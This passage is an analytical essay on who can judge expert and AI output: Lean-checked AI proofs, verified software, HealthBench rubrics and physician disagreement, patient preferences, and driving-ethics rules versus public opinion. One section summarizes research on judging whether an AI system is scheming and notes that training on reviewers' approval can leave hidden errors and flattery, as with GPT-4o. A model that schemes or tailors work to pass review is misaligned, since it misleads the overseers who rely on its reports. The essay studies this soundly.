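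The written paper can also differ from the Lean version. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. But mathematicians who study the paper to learn the method are studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

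### What mathematicians objected to

Many mathematicians accepted that the Navier–Stokes result was correct but were still unhappy with it. The paper is 166 dense pages long, and James Maynard of Oxford told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said that, as a journal editor, he would have put one of the October papers straight in the bin.

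Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* gives a more favourable account of a proof that solved a problem Yuen had left open in 2016. Yuen presumed the proof was correct because there was reportedly a Lean version, and was pleased that it began where the 2016 paper had stopped. Although the Lean version removed most of the reason to doubt the result, it did little to help Yuen understand the proof, which Yuen still needed time to digest.

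Someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true can do without understanding the proof. Mathematicians usually want the method as well, so that they can use it elsewhere. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for the 6 October results but expected that people who understood the ideas would eventually find some. Aaronson adds that people could leave the understanding to AI too, if they were happy to. Checking proofs in Lean cannot settle whether they should be, because that depends on what mathematics is for.

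Lean also cannot determine which problems were worth solving. The 372 problems came from about 4,000 that OpenAI had put to its model. AGMAI wants labs to explain how they choose problems and to report how many comparable ones their models fail to solve. It also wants labs that release proofs nobody understands to help pay for efforts to understand them, with existing non-profits deciding how to spend the money. These recommendations draw on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians.

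OpenAI accepted part of this argument. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October with the local smoothing proof, calls such manuscripts "raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand three new results. The experts advised a different approach for each result.

| Result | Who would explain it | What OpenAI released |
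|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing conjecture | Any mathematicians who wished to | The paper and the Lean proof |
| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how fast algorithms can solve certain logic problems | Three computer scientists, two of whom had helped propose the hypothesis | The paper and the Lean proof |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics | Five physicists | No proof until the group decides |

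The groups are unpaid, but they sign no confidentiality agreements and may publish their own conclusions, according to *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?*, a Polish report from Kopalnia Wiedzy. OpenAI does not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries and gave the Simons Foundation $5 million for workshops and conferences about those discoveries.

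AGMAI had advised against giving selected people early access. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists its reasons as unequal access, biased selection and borrowed reputation, where a result may gain credibility from the famous people attached to it. AGMAI began when OpenAI approached some of its members about an advisory board and they formed an independent group instead. Its members take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions.

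The Yang–Mills proof drew the most criticism. It is 1,147 pages long, and the five physicists want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. OpenAI says it finished the Lean version on 16 October, but outsiders could not see exactly what that version proves. Peter Woit wrote in a blog post, *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, that he could not tell from the announcement whether "existence" meant existence in a limited volume or in unlimited space, which is harder to prove. He later accepted that OpenAI appeared to mean unlimited space.

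Experts need to read the formal statement before they can say what Lean has checked. The 1,147-page manuscript might confuse non-specialists, which is a case for letting specialists see it first but a weak reason to withhold the formal statement. AGMAI called for the immediate release of the details. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, mathematicians complained that such secrecy made needless errors more likely and could create an illusion of progress. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, said the labs were doing only one part of the job.

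### What a user can rely on in checked software

Ordinary people depend on software more directly than on wave equations, and most of them cannot read its code either. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. In some cases, Claude first fixed bugs it had found. Such proofs have traditionally taken experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

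One of the properties is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover multi-threaded programs, programs other than the tests, larger inputs, or other kinds of errors.

| Part of the property | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Single-threaded | Programs that run one sequence of instructions at a time | Clashes between sequences that run at once |
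| Test programs | Particular programs built from the library | Mistakes in how other programs use it |
| Memory error | Crashes caused by misusing memory | Wrong answers, and programs that never finish |
| Up to a set size | Every input within the limit | Any longer input |

Within its limits, this guarantee is far stronger than any that testing could provide. Suppose the limit were 64 bytes. There would be about 10^154 possible inputs of that length alone, too many to test. But the proof would not cover a 65-byte input sent by an attacker. A developer who knew the limit could reject longer inputs before they reached the library, but one told only that the library was "formally verified" would not know to do so. Someone building a web server that handles many requests at once could rely on the proof for much less.

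An expert therefore has to compare these conditions with how a product uses the library, which is much less work than reading all the code. The expert also has to consider which property was proved, because a proof can be valid even if the property is unimportant. Choosing the property may be harder than it is in mathematics. Specialists had discussed the local smoothing conjecture for 35 years, but few libraries come with an agreed definition of what makes them secure.

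### Work that no checker can settle

For much expert work, nobody can write down a formal statement to check. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) describes how the research group tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, which are faults a report can have even if every number in it is right.

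The graders gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The benchmarks evidently didn't measure something that mattered to the graders. Other organisations might mark the same work differently, but Epoch AI's standard is the right one for deciding whether Epoch AI could hand its work over to AI.

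The models also preferred their own output to better human work. LLM judges can match clinicians fairly well on narrow questions, but a developer who replaced Epoch AI's graders with these models would probably get an overly favourable result.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that such judgements can always be broken into parts that are easy to check. They call a task "crisp" if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on it, as with a proof, and "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. They are concerned with those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main example is deciding whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal.

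Splitting up that decision produces smaller questions that experts may also disagree about, such as how much researchers can learn about one model from an experiment on another. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how far this holds for safety research.

Reviewers also have to combine the answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of scheming start out even and each of ten sound papers halves them. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, with a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The probability is then 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 10%. A reviewer could check every paper, find no mistake and still underestimate the risk a hundredfold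 by treating the papers as independent. The same problem arises with biosecurity experts who have all read the same research.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to make errors harder to find. Training models on reviewers' approval will tend to leave the errors that reviewers miss, much as training on users' approval made GPT-4o flatter them. Some arguments may also be too unfamiliar for any human to follow. Lean can still check a proof like that, but nobody knows how to state "this system is not scheming" in Lean. Later experiments often correct mistakes in physics, but a mistaken verdict that an AI system is safe may be discovered only after the deployed system has done harm.

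This argument is about future research, and experiments could weaken it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts tasks that experts can already judge, to see whether methods such as splitting bring the non-experts' answers closer to the experts'.

Formal checking could still take over parts of safety research. If a developer proved that the code for an experiment met its specification, reviewers could stop checking the code against it. As in mathematics and software, this would reduce what other people had to trust experts for, but it would not remove the need for experts. Anyone evaluating a company's safety claims would still have to decide whether the specification was right and whether the experiment measured anything that mattered.

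## Doctors judging medical answers on patients' behalf

No program can check a medical answer the way Lean checks a proof, so OpenAI asked doctors to write down what a good answer should contain. The result was HealthBench, a public test for medical chatbots that the company released in 2025. Each of its 5,000 realistic conversations has a rubric that lists what a reply should gain or lose points for. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build the test, and the rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria.

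### How a rubric becomes a score

A criterion is worth anything from −10 to +10 points, and the marker decides only whether the reply meets it. Suppose a chatbot tells the patient on warfarin to avoid ibuprofen because the combination can cause serious bleeding. It recommends paracetamol for her knee instead, but adds that a day or two of ibuprofen is unlikely to hurt. An invented rubric with three items would score the reply like this:

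| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against combining ibuprofen with warfarin and says why | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +6 | No | 0 |
| Suggests that a short course of ibuprofen is safe | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The reply earns 2 of the 16 points available, or 12.5%. Another doctor might think the reply had warned her firmly enough, and mark the third criterion as not met. That one yes-or-no judgement would raise the score to 10 out of 16, or 62.5%. The score also depends on the weights, and if the penalty had been 4 points instead of 8, the first doctor's marks would have given 37.5%. The reply gets no credit for recommending paracetamol, which may be the part the patient found most useful.

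Doctors write the rubrics, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades answers against them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as they agreed with each other. Answers from GPT-4.1 and o3, another OpenAI model, also scored higher than answers written by physicians. But a rubric gives credit for each listed item, and a busy doctor who writes four good sentences will probably cover fewer items than a model that writes four paragraphs.

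To check the marking, OpenAI had 186 of the physicians mark replies against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 marks. Usually two physicians judged whether a reply met a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would have agreed in about 65% of cases by chance alone, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.36. OpenAI reports lower agreement, at 55 to 75%, probably because its measure gives the rarer "not met" marks equal weight.

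Differences in overall strictness explained little of the doctors' disagreement, accounting for only 2.4% of the variation in marks. The criterion used accounted for 15.8%, and about half of that came from doctors applying the same criterion differently, as the three psychiatrists had done with replies to people in distress. The remaining 82% was specific to the case. It includes any inconsistency in each doctor's own marking, which nobody could measure because no doctor marked the same case twice.

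Ambiguous or incomplete questions explained only about 3% of the variation in physicians' disagreement. Physicians split on 28% of cases when the user's question was ambiguous or left something out, compared with 13% when it was clear. The rate was also 13% when the question was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain. Doctors who know the evidence is mixed can agree that a reply should say so, but they may imagine different patients if they don't know, for example, whether the patient is pregnant. Developers can reduce this source of disagreement by writing clearer, more complete questions.

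Applying many of the shared criteria takes more than checking facts. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the requirements in these criteria. By majority vote, 70% were normative, meaning they depend on a view of what is appropriate. This figure is rough because the models didn't agree well. Physicians disagreed slightly more on criteria with more normative wording. Patients might set some of these standards differently, but HealthBench did not include their views.

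An average score can hide dangerous replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that leading models had doubled their HealthBench scores within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower. The models were still unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for missing information.

*HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI's 2026 successor to *HealthBench*, uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT: advice on patients' care, paperwork and medical research. Three or more physicians write and adjudicate each rubric over three phases, which should remove careless criteria. Physicians are better placed to mark these answers than the answers in the original test, because they are marking on behalf of fellow clinicians. This also makes the new test weaker evidence about answers meant for patients.

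### Whether patients could do the marking

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how well ordinary people could grade medical answers meant for patients. A version of the study appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them.

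| Source of the answer | Called valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Willingness to follow it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The readers rated the AI's low-accuracy answers at least as highly as the doctors' answers. Worryingly, they were also about as willing to follow poor advice as good advice, and the differences could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer and were right only about half the time.

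The "low accuracy" label was broad, however, and included answers to which three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". Some of the physicians may also have been biased against the AI. Three of them later graded the doctors' answers, knowing which answers came from the AI, and rated the AI's significantly lower. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the answers that readers seemed to trust too much may therefore have been no worse than a doctor's. Doctors who grade answers should not be told the source.

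GPT-3 is also long out of date. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 answer 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and least harmful. Ten lay raters gave all three models similar, favourable ratings. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers more accurate and complete. But they tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate, so lay ratings still had some value.

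The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. The lay raters averaged about 25 years old, and most of the physicians were still in training. The two groups also rated different qualities, with physicians judging qualities such as accuracy and harm, and lay raters scoring ease of understanding, trustworthiness and how usable the advice was. The physicians flagged almost no invented facts, so there were few errors of that kind for lay raters to miss.

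The average ratings of the two groups were about equally reliable, with an ICC of 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay raters, but there were twice as many lay raters. The standard formula for averages gives an ICC of about 0.16 for a single physician and 0.09 for a single lay rater. On these figures, a developer should not rely on a single rater from either group.

### When a good answer doesn't help

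A doctor who grades a reply can usually see the whole case and knows which words in the reply matter, while a patient has to decide what to tell the chatbot and then what to do about its advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults that measured how much goes wrong in those two decisions.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. The researchers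 also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Stage | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 91 to 99% | 49 to 65% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66 to 73% | Not reported |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing what to do, and had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

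Some of the trouble came from users leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of what the model needed, though in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Users also had trouble picking out the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right, and of the conditions that participants then listed, only 39% were right. Small differences in wording could also matter a great deal. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room while the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

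Tests without real users did not reveal the problem. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the relevant conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but their results for a given scenario did not predict how well real people would name conditions.

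The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting users to mention details they left out. People with a real headache might also describe it better than people reading about one, or worse if they were frightened. The gap was much smaller for choosing what to do, which matters more than naming the condition. The models alone averaged only 56% on that choice, so much of their advice was wrong even without a user involved.

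Even so, a doctor grading a finished reply would have missed much of this. HealthBench has criteria for whether a reply asks for missing information, and asking would have helped in many of these conversations. But physicians disagreed about those criteria more than any other kind, splitting on 30% of cases. Asking patients whether they liked a reply wouldn't reveal much either. Developers have to watch people use the chatbot and check what they decide to do.

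### When doctors misjudge what patients want

A patient who understands every fact may still have to choose between treatments. In *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012) argue that doctors need an accurate "preference diagnosis" as much as a medical one, because every treatment has its own mix of risks, benefits and side effects. They call a mistaken preference diagnosis silent because doctors rarely find out about it, as their King's Fund report, *Patients' preferences matter*, explains.

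Their most striking example comes from an earlier study of breast cancer. In the summary by Dartmouth (2012), the college where Mulley worked, doctors believed 71% of patients would rate keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Fierce Healthcare's *Doctors often misdiagnose patient treatment preferences* describes it instead as patients' number one priority, a stricter test, so the direction of the doctors' error is clearer than its exact size.

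Fierce Healthcare also describes a study of men with benign prostate disease. Once they learned about the risk of sexual dysfunction, 40% fewer of them preferred surgery. The men needed medical knowledge to turn a stated preference into an informed one, but a doctor could not have predicted from that knowledge which of them would change their minds.

Even relatives, who know the patient, often mispredict what the patient would want. When someone is unconscious or has severe dementia, a surrogate, usually the next of kin or a person the patient picked in advance, has to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies that tested surrogates' predictions with imaginary illnesses. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 68% of the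 time. They were no more accurate when the patient had picked them or had already discussed treatment preferences with them.

Later findings are much the same. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports a median prediction accuracy of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%. In one of the studies it covers, prior discussion was associated with better predictions, but *I Wish I Knew* (2025) concludes from the wider research that neither discussion nor formal planning reliably improves accuracy.

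Even these figures may overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes, because many choices are easy to guess. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013), surrogates correctly predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so guessing "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.18.

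Doctors appear to be worse than surrogates, such as relatives, at predicting what treatment incapacitated patients would want. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz and colleagues cite several studies that found this. They also tested a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if the treatment gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In the same scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4%.

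The surrogates probably scored above 68% because these scenarios were easier than average. Still, the rule did as well as people who knew the patient, even though it took no account of who the patient was. Shalowitz and colleagues expect a statistical predictor using age, religion and other characteristics to be more accurate than surrogates, but they had no data to test this.

A more accurate prediction would not settle who should decide. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022) reports interviews with 26 surrogates, people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported using statistical predictors of patients' preferences, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use them. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests rather than guessing the patient's wishes.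 Some also worried that hospitals might use predictors as a reason to deny expensive care.

Surrogates have to guess what a patient wants because the patient can't answer. There is much less excuse for guessing what a chatbot user wants, since the user can be asked. But asking is only useful if the answer affects what happens next. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a study in which patients' expressed wishes matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time.

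### What a doctor can mark and what needs asking

If a man with an enlarged prostate asks a chatbot whether he should have surgery, a doctor could assess only some parts of the reply on his behalf.

| Part of the reply | Who can judge it | How to check the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| How often surgery works and how often it causes sexual problems | A doctor | Clinical evidence |
| Which symptoms mean he should go to hospital today | Mostly a doctor | Clinical evidence, plus a decision about how many needless visits to accept |
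| Whether he can understand the reply and act on it | Nobody, just by reading it | Tests with patients |
| Whether better sleep is worth the risk of sexual problems | The man himself | Ask him once he knows the risk |
| How much detail he wants | The man himself | Ask him |

A rubric can still account for his preferences indirectly. A doctor can mark whether the chatbot explained the sexual side effects and asked how he felt about them before recommending anything. A criterion that awarded 10 points for recommending surgery would apply the rubric author's preferences to every man who asked. Two men with the same symptoms might rightly get different recommendations, and a doctor could give both replies full marks only if the rubric allowed for what each man had said.

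Advice about emergencies is harder to divide between medical judgement and patients' preferences. Suppose that 1 in 200 people who describe a certain headache has a brain haemorrhage. A chatbot that sends them all to hospital will send 199 people there unnecessarily for each haemorrhage it catches. Doctors can estimate the 1 in 200, and they know how crowding affects an emergency department. But whether 199 needless visits are too many also depends on how people weigh a wasted night against a small chance of death. Citizens' juries have considered a comparable trade-off in medical AI, between accuracy and explanation. The needless visits would also mean longer waits for other patients, including those who had never used the chatbot.

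## Expert rules and public values in automated driving and medical AI

Deciding how many needless hospital visits to accept for each haemorrhage caught is partly a question of values, and self-driving cars raise similar questions. If a car's brakes fail and it cannot avoid everyone in its path, its program will determine whom it hits. Nobody knows how often this will happen, and it may be very rare. But engineers have to write the program in advance, and the people at risk include pedestrians who never chose to use such a car. In 2017, a commission of German experts published rules for these cases. Around the same time, a website called the Moral Machine was collecting millions of people's opinions about such cases.

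### What the German commission decided

Germany's transport minister appointed 14 people to the commission, including its chair, Udo di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The other members included professors of law, philosophy and business ethics, a Catholic bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the national automobile club and the federation of consumer organisations. The club and the federation could claim to speak for drivers and consumers, but the minister did not choose the members as a representative sample of the population. The commission heard from outside experts, tried out experimental cars and met in full session five times.

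The report *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules. Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property. Rule 9 forbids cars from choosing between people based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of people injured may be justifiable.

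The commission reconciles these seemingly inconsistent parts of rule 9 by considering what people know when engineers write the program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one program gives everyone a 10 in a million chance of dying in a crash each year, and another, which steers towards smaller groups, gives everyone a 6 in a million chance. Everyone has reason to prefer the safer program in advance, including the people it will eventually kill, because nobody knows who they will be. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom no one can identify beforehand.

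The commission refuses to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. It follows a 2006 judgment of the Constitutional Court, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, even if those people are passengers on a hijacked plane. The commission admits that lawyers and philosophers dispute this position. Its members could not fully agree about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the car can only affect how many survive, and they asked for further study.

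The argument from vaccination works only if the program lowers the risk for everyone equally. A program that favoured children would not do this, because it would shift risk from children to adults. One could reply that favouring children, unlike favouring women, would give everyone both the benefit and the added risk over a whole life, because every adult was once a child. But people who were already old when the cars arrived would get only the added risk.

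That August, the German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, a notice by the law firm Bird & Bird.

### What Moral Machine users chose

Visitors to the Moral Machine saw two pictures of the same accident and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one example, a car with failed brakes could stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million such decisions by people in 233 countries and territories.

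Each session had 13 dilemmas, which together varied nine factors, such as the number of people in each group, their ages, and whether they were crossing legally. Since several factors changed at once, the researchers had to separate their effects statistically. For age, they took the probability that users spared younger characters and subtracted the probability that they spared older ones, averaging over everything else. The difference was 0.49. If *p* is the share of young-against-old choices in which the young survived, then

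p − (1 − p) = 0.49,

so *p* is about 0.745. Users spared the younger group roughly three times in four. Only the preferences for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones were of similar strength.

| Choice | German rules | Moral Machine users |
|---|---|---|
| People or animals | People first | Strongly favoured people |
| More people or fewer | General programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable, but no offsetting of victims | Strongly favoured saving more |
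| Young or old | No distinction allowed | Strongly favoured the young |
| Women or men | No distinction allowed | Favoured women, less strongly |
| Passengers or pedestrians | People who create the risk must not sacrifice people who do not | Slightly favoured pedestrians |

The commission and the public therefore agree about animals and nearly agree about numbers, but they disagree about age. Awad and colleagues do not think governments must follow the public on age, but they warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

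The users were volunteers who found a popular website, so they did not represent their countries, and the researchers say policymakers should not treat the results as the final word. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in Latin America. But among the nearly half a million users who answered questions about themselves, no split by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion reversed any of the main preferences.

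### When the form of the question shapes the answer

Users of the Moral Machine had to pick one of two outcomes in each dilemma, so they could not say that age should not matter. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that this forced choice created much of the apparent preference for unequal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how they wanted self-driving cars to behave. Among those who had to choose between killing men to save women and the reverse, 87.7% saved the women. Among those who could also choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9% did so. Given the same option for children and elderly people, about 80% chose equal treatment.

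In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's paper, Awad and colleagues argued that the new option had an unfair advantage because it was the only one that did not mention killing. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection with a second study, in which the option described the car as deciding whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). The wording did matter, though, as support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points between the two studies on half the questions.

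The reply also included unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself. After their 13 decisions, users could move a slider for each factor to show how much it should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, equal treatment was the most common answer for gender, fitness and social status, although the same users' decisions had favoured high-status characters. Slider settings for age still clearly favoured the young.

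These users had just made a series of forced choices, and each slider started at a position estimated from those choices, which may have pulled their answers towards them. The reply's results for people who moved a slider reduce this worry but don't remove it. Bigman and Gray's main sample was closer to the general population but covered only two Western countries. The public seems to agree with the commission on gender and status when people have a way to say so, but the evidence on age conflicts.

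Some of the conflict may come from people answering two different questions. Someone might spare the child in a picture and still not want cars to guess the ages of everyone in the road. When Bigman and Gray offered 993 people a choice between two cars, 89.9% chose the one whose decisions depended only on factors such as the number of people at risk, over one that also used personal features. However, those features included gender and social status as well as age, so neither car suited someone who wanted special protection for children but no other use of personal features.

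People's answers also depend on their role. Three of the Moral Machine's researchers had earlier surveyed nearly 2,000 people, who thought a car should value its occupants and pedestrians equally but would prefer to buy one that put the occupants first. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes this as an example of how inconsistent moral instincts can be. But people may simply want different things as citizens than as buyers, and a carmaker that studied only its sales would learn only what they want as buyers.

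### Whether ethicists' judgements are steadier

If the public's answers shift with the wording, one alternative is to leave such questions to professional ethicists. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether wording affects philosophers less. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

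Part of the test used a well-known puzzle about an unusual disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. Programme A will save 200 of them. Programme B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. A second version describes the same programmes by their deaths. Under A, 600 people will die, and under B there is a one in four chance that nobody will. The outcomes are identical, so a consistent judge should give the same answer to both versions.

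| First scenario described by | Philosophers choosing the gamble | Others choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| How many people die | 79% | 83% |
| How many people are saved | 32% | 43% |

These figures combine answers to the disease scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident. The change in wording shifted the philosophers' answers by 47 percentage points and the others' by 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

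All respondents also judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone stops or diverts it, killing one other person. People usually object less to flipping a switch than to pushing a man into the boxcar's path. But respondents were more likely to rate the two as equally bad when the push came first (45%) than when the switch came first (24%).

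Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions under which expertise would help. They told half the respondents to think about other ways of describing each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This roughly doubled the time people spent on the first trolley case but did not detectably reduce the effects of order or wording. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or who said their opinions had been stable beforehand, were no more consistent. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who treated the trolley cases alike rose from 26% to 56% when the order changed. This shift was larger than for other philosophers, though the difference may be due to chance.

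One defence of switching is that the two descriptions of the disease differ slightly in meaning. "200 people will be saved" might suggest at least 200, and "600 people will die" at least 600, in which case switching would be reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts, who know the puzzle, should then have switched less often, but they did not.

The philosophers' results do not show that the German commission's rules are equally arbitrary. The commission's members had months to argue and had to give reasons consistent with earlier law, whereas the philosophers spent a minute or two alone with a questionnaire. General principles may also be more stable than verdicts on cases, though the evidence is mixed. In the 2015 study, the order of the cases made little difference to whether philosophers thought it worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect; 59% agreed after seeing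 the cases in one order and 62% after seeing them in the other. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that order substantially influenced which principles philosophers endorsed.

Ethicists can still notice when a rule has a bad consequence or conflicts with another rule. For example, the commission saw that putting people before property could cause harm if the property were a tanker full of oil. This work improves other people's decisions even if ethicists have no better instincts about whom to save.

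### Two citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

Moral Machine users gave stated preferences, often within seconds. A citizens' jury, a small group chosen to resemble the population, is meant to find informed preferences by hearing evidence, deliberating for days and voting. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two juries held in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each had 18 members, who were paid £500 for five days' work.

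The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and making decisions about offenders. For each use, they chose among three systems. One was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully. Another was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation. The last was more accurate than any expert but gave no explanation. The jurors heard from witnesses, discussed the systems in small groups and then voted in secret.

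| Use | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Because an accurate diagnosis could save a life, many jurors felt that an explanation would add little. Jurors in Coventry said of the kidney case, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". By contrast, jurors thought a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender could use one to change. They also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice, and thought explanations would help people find and challenge the bias.

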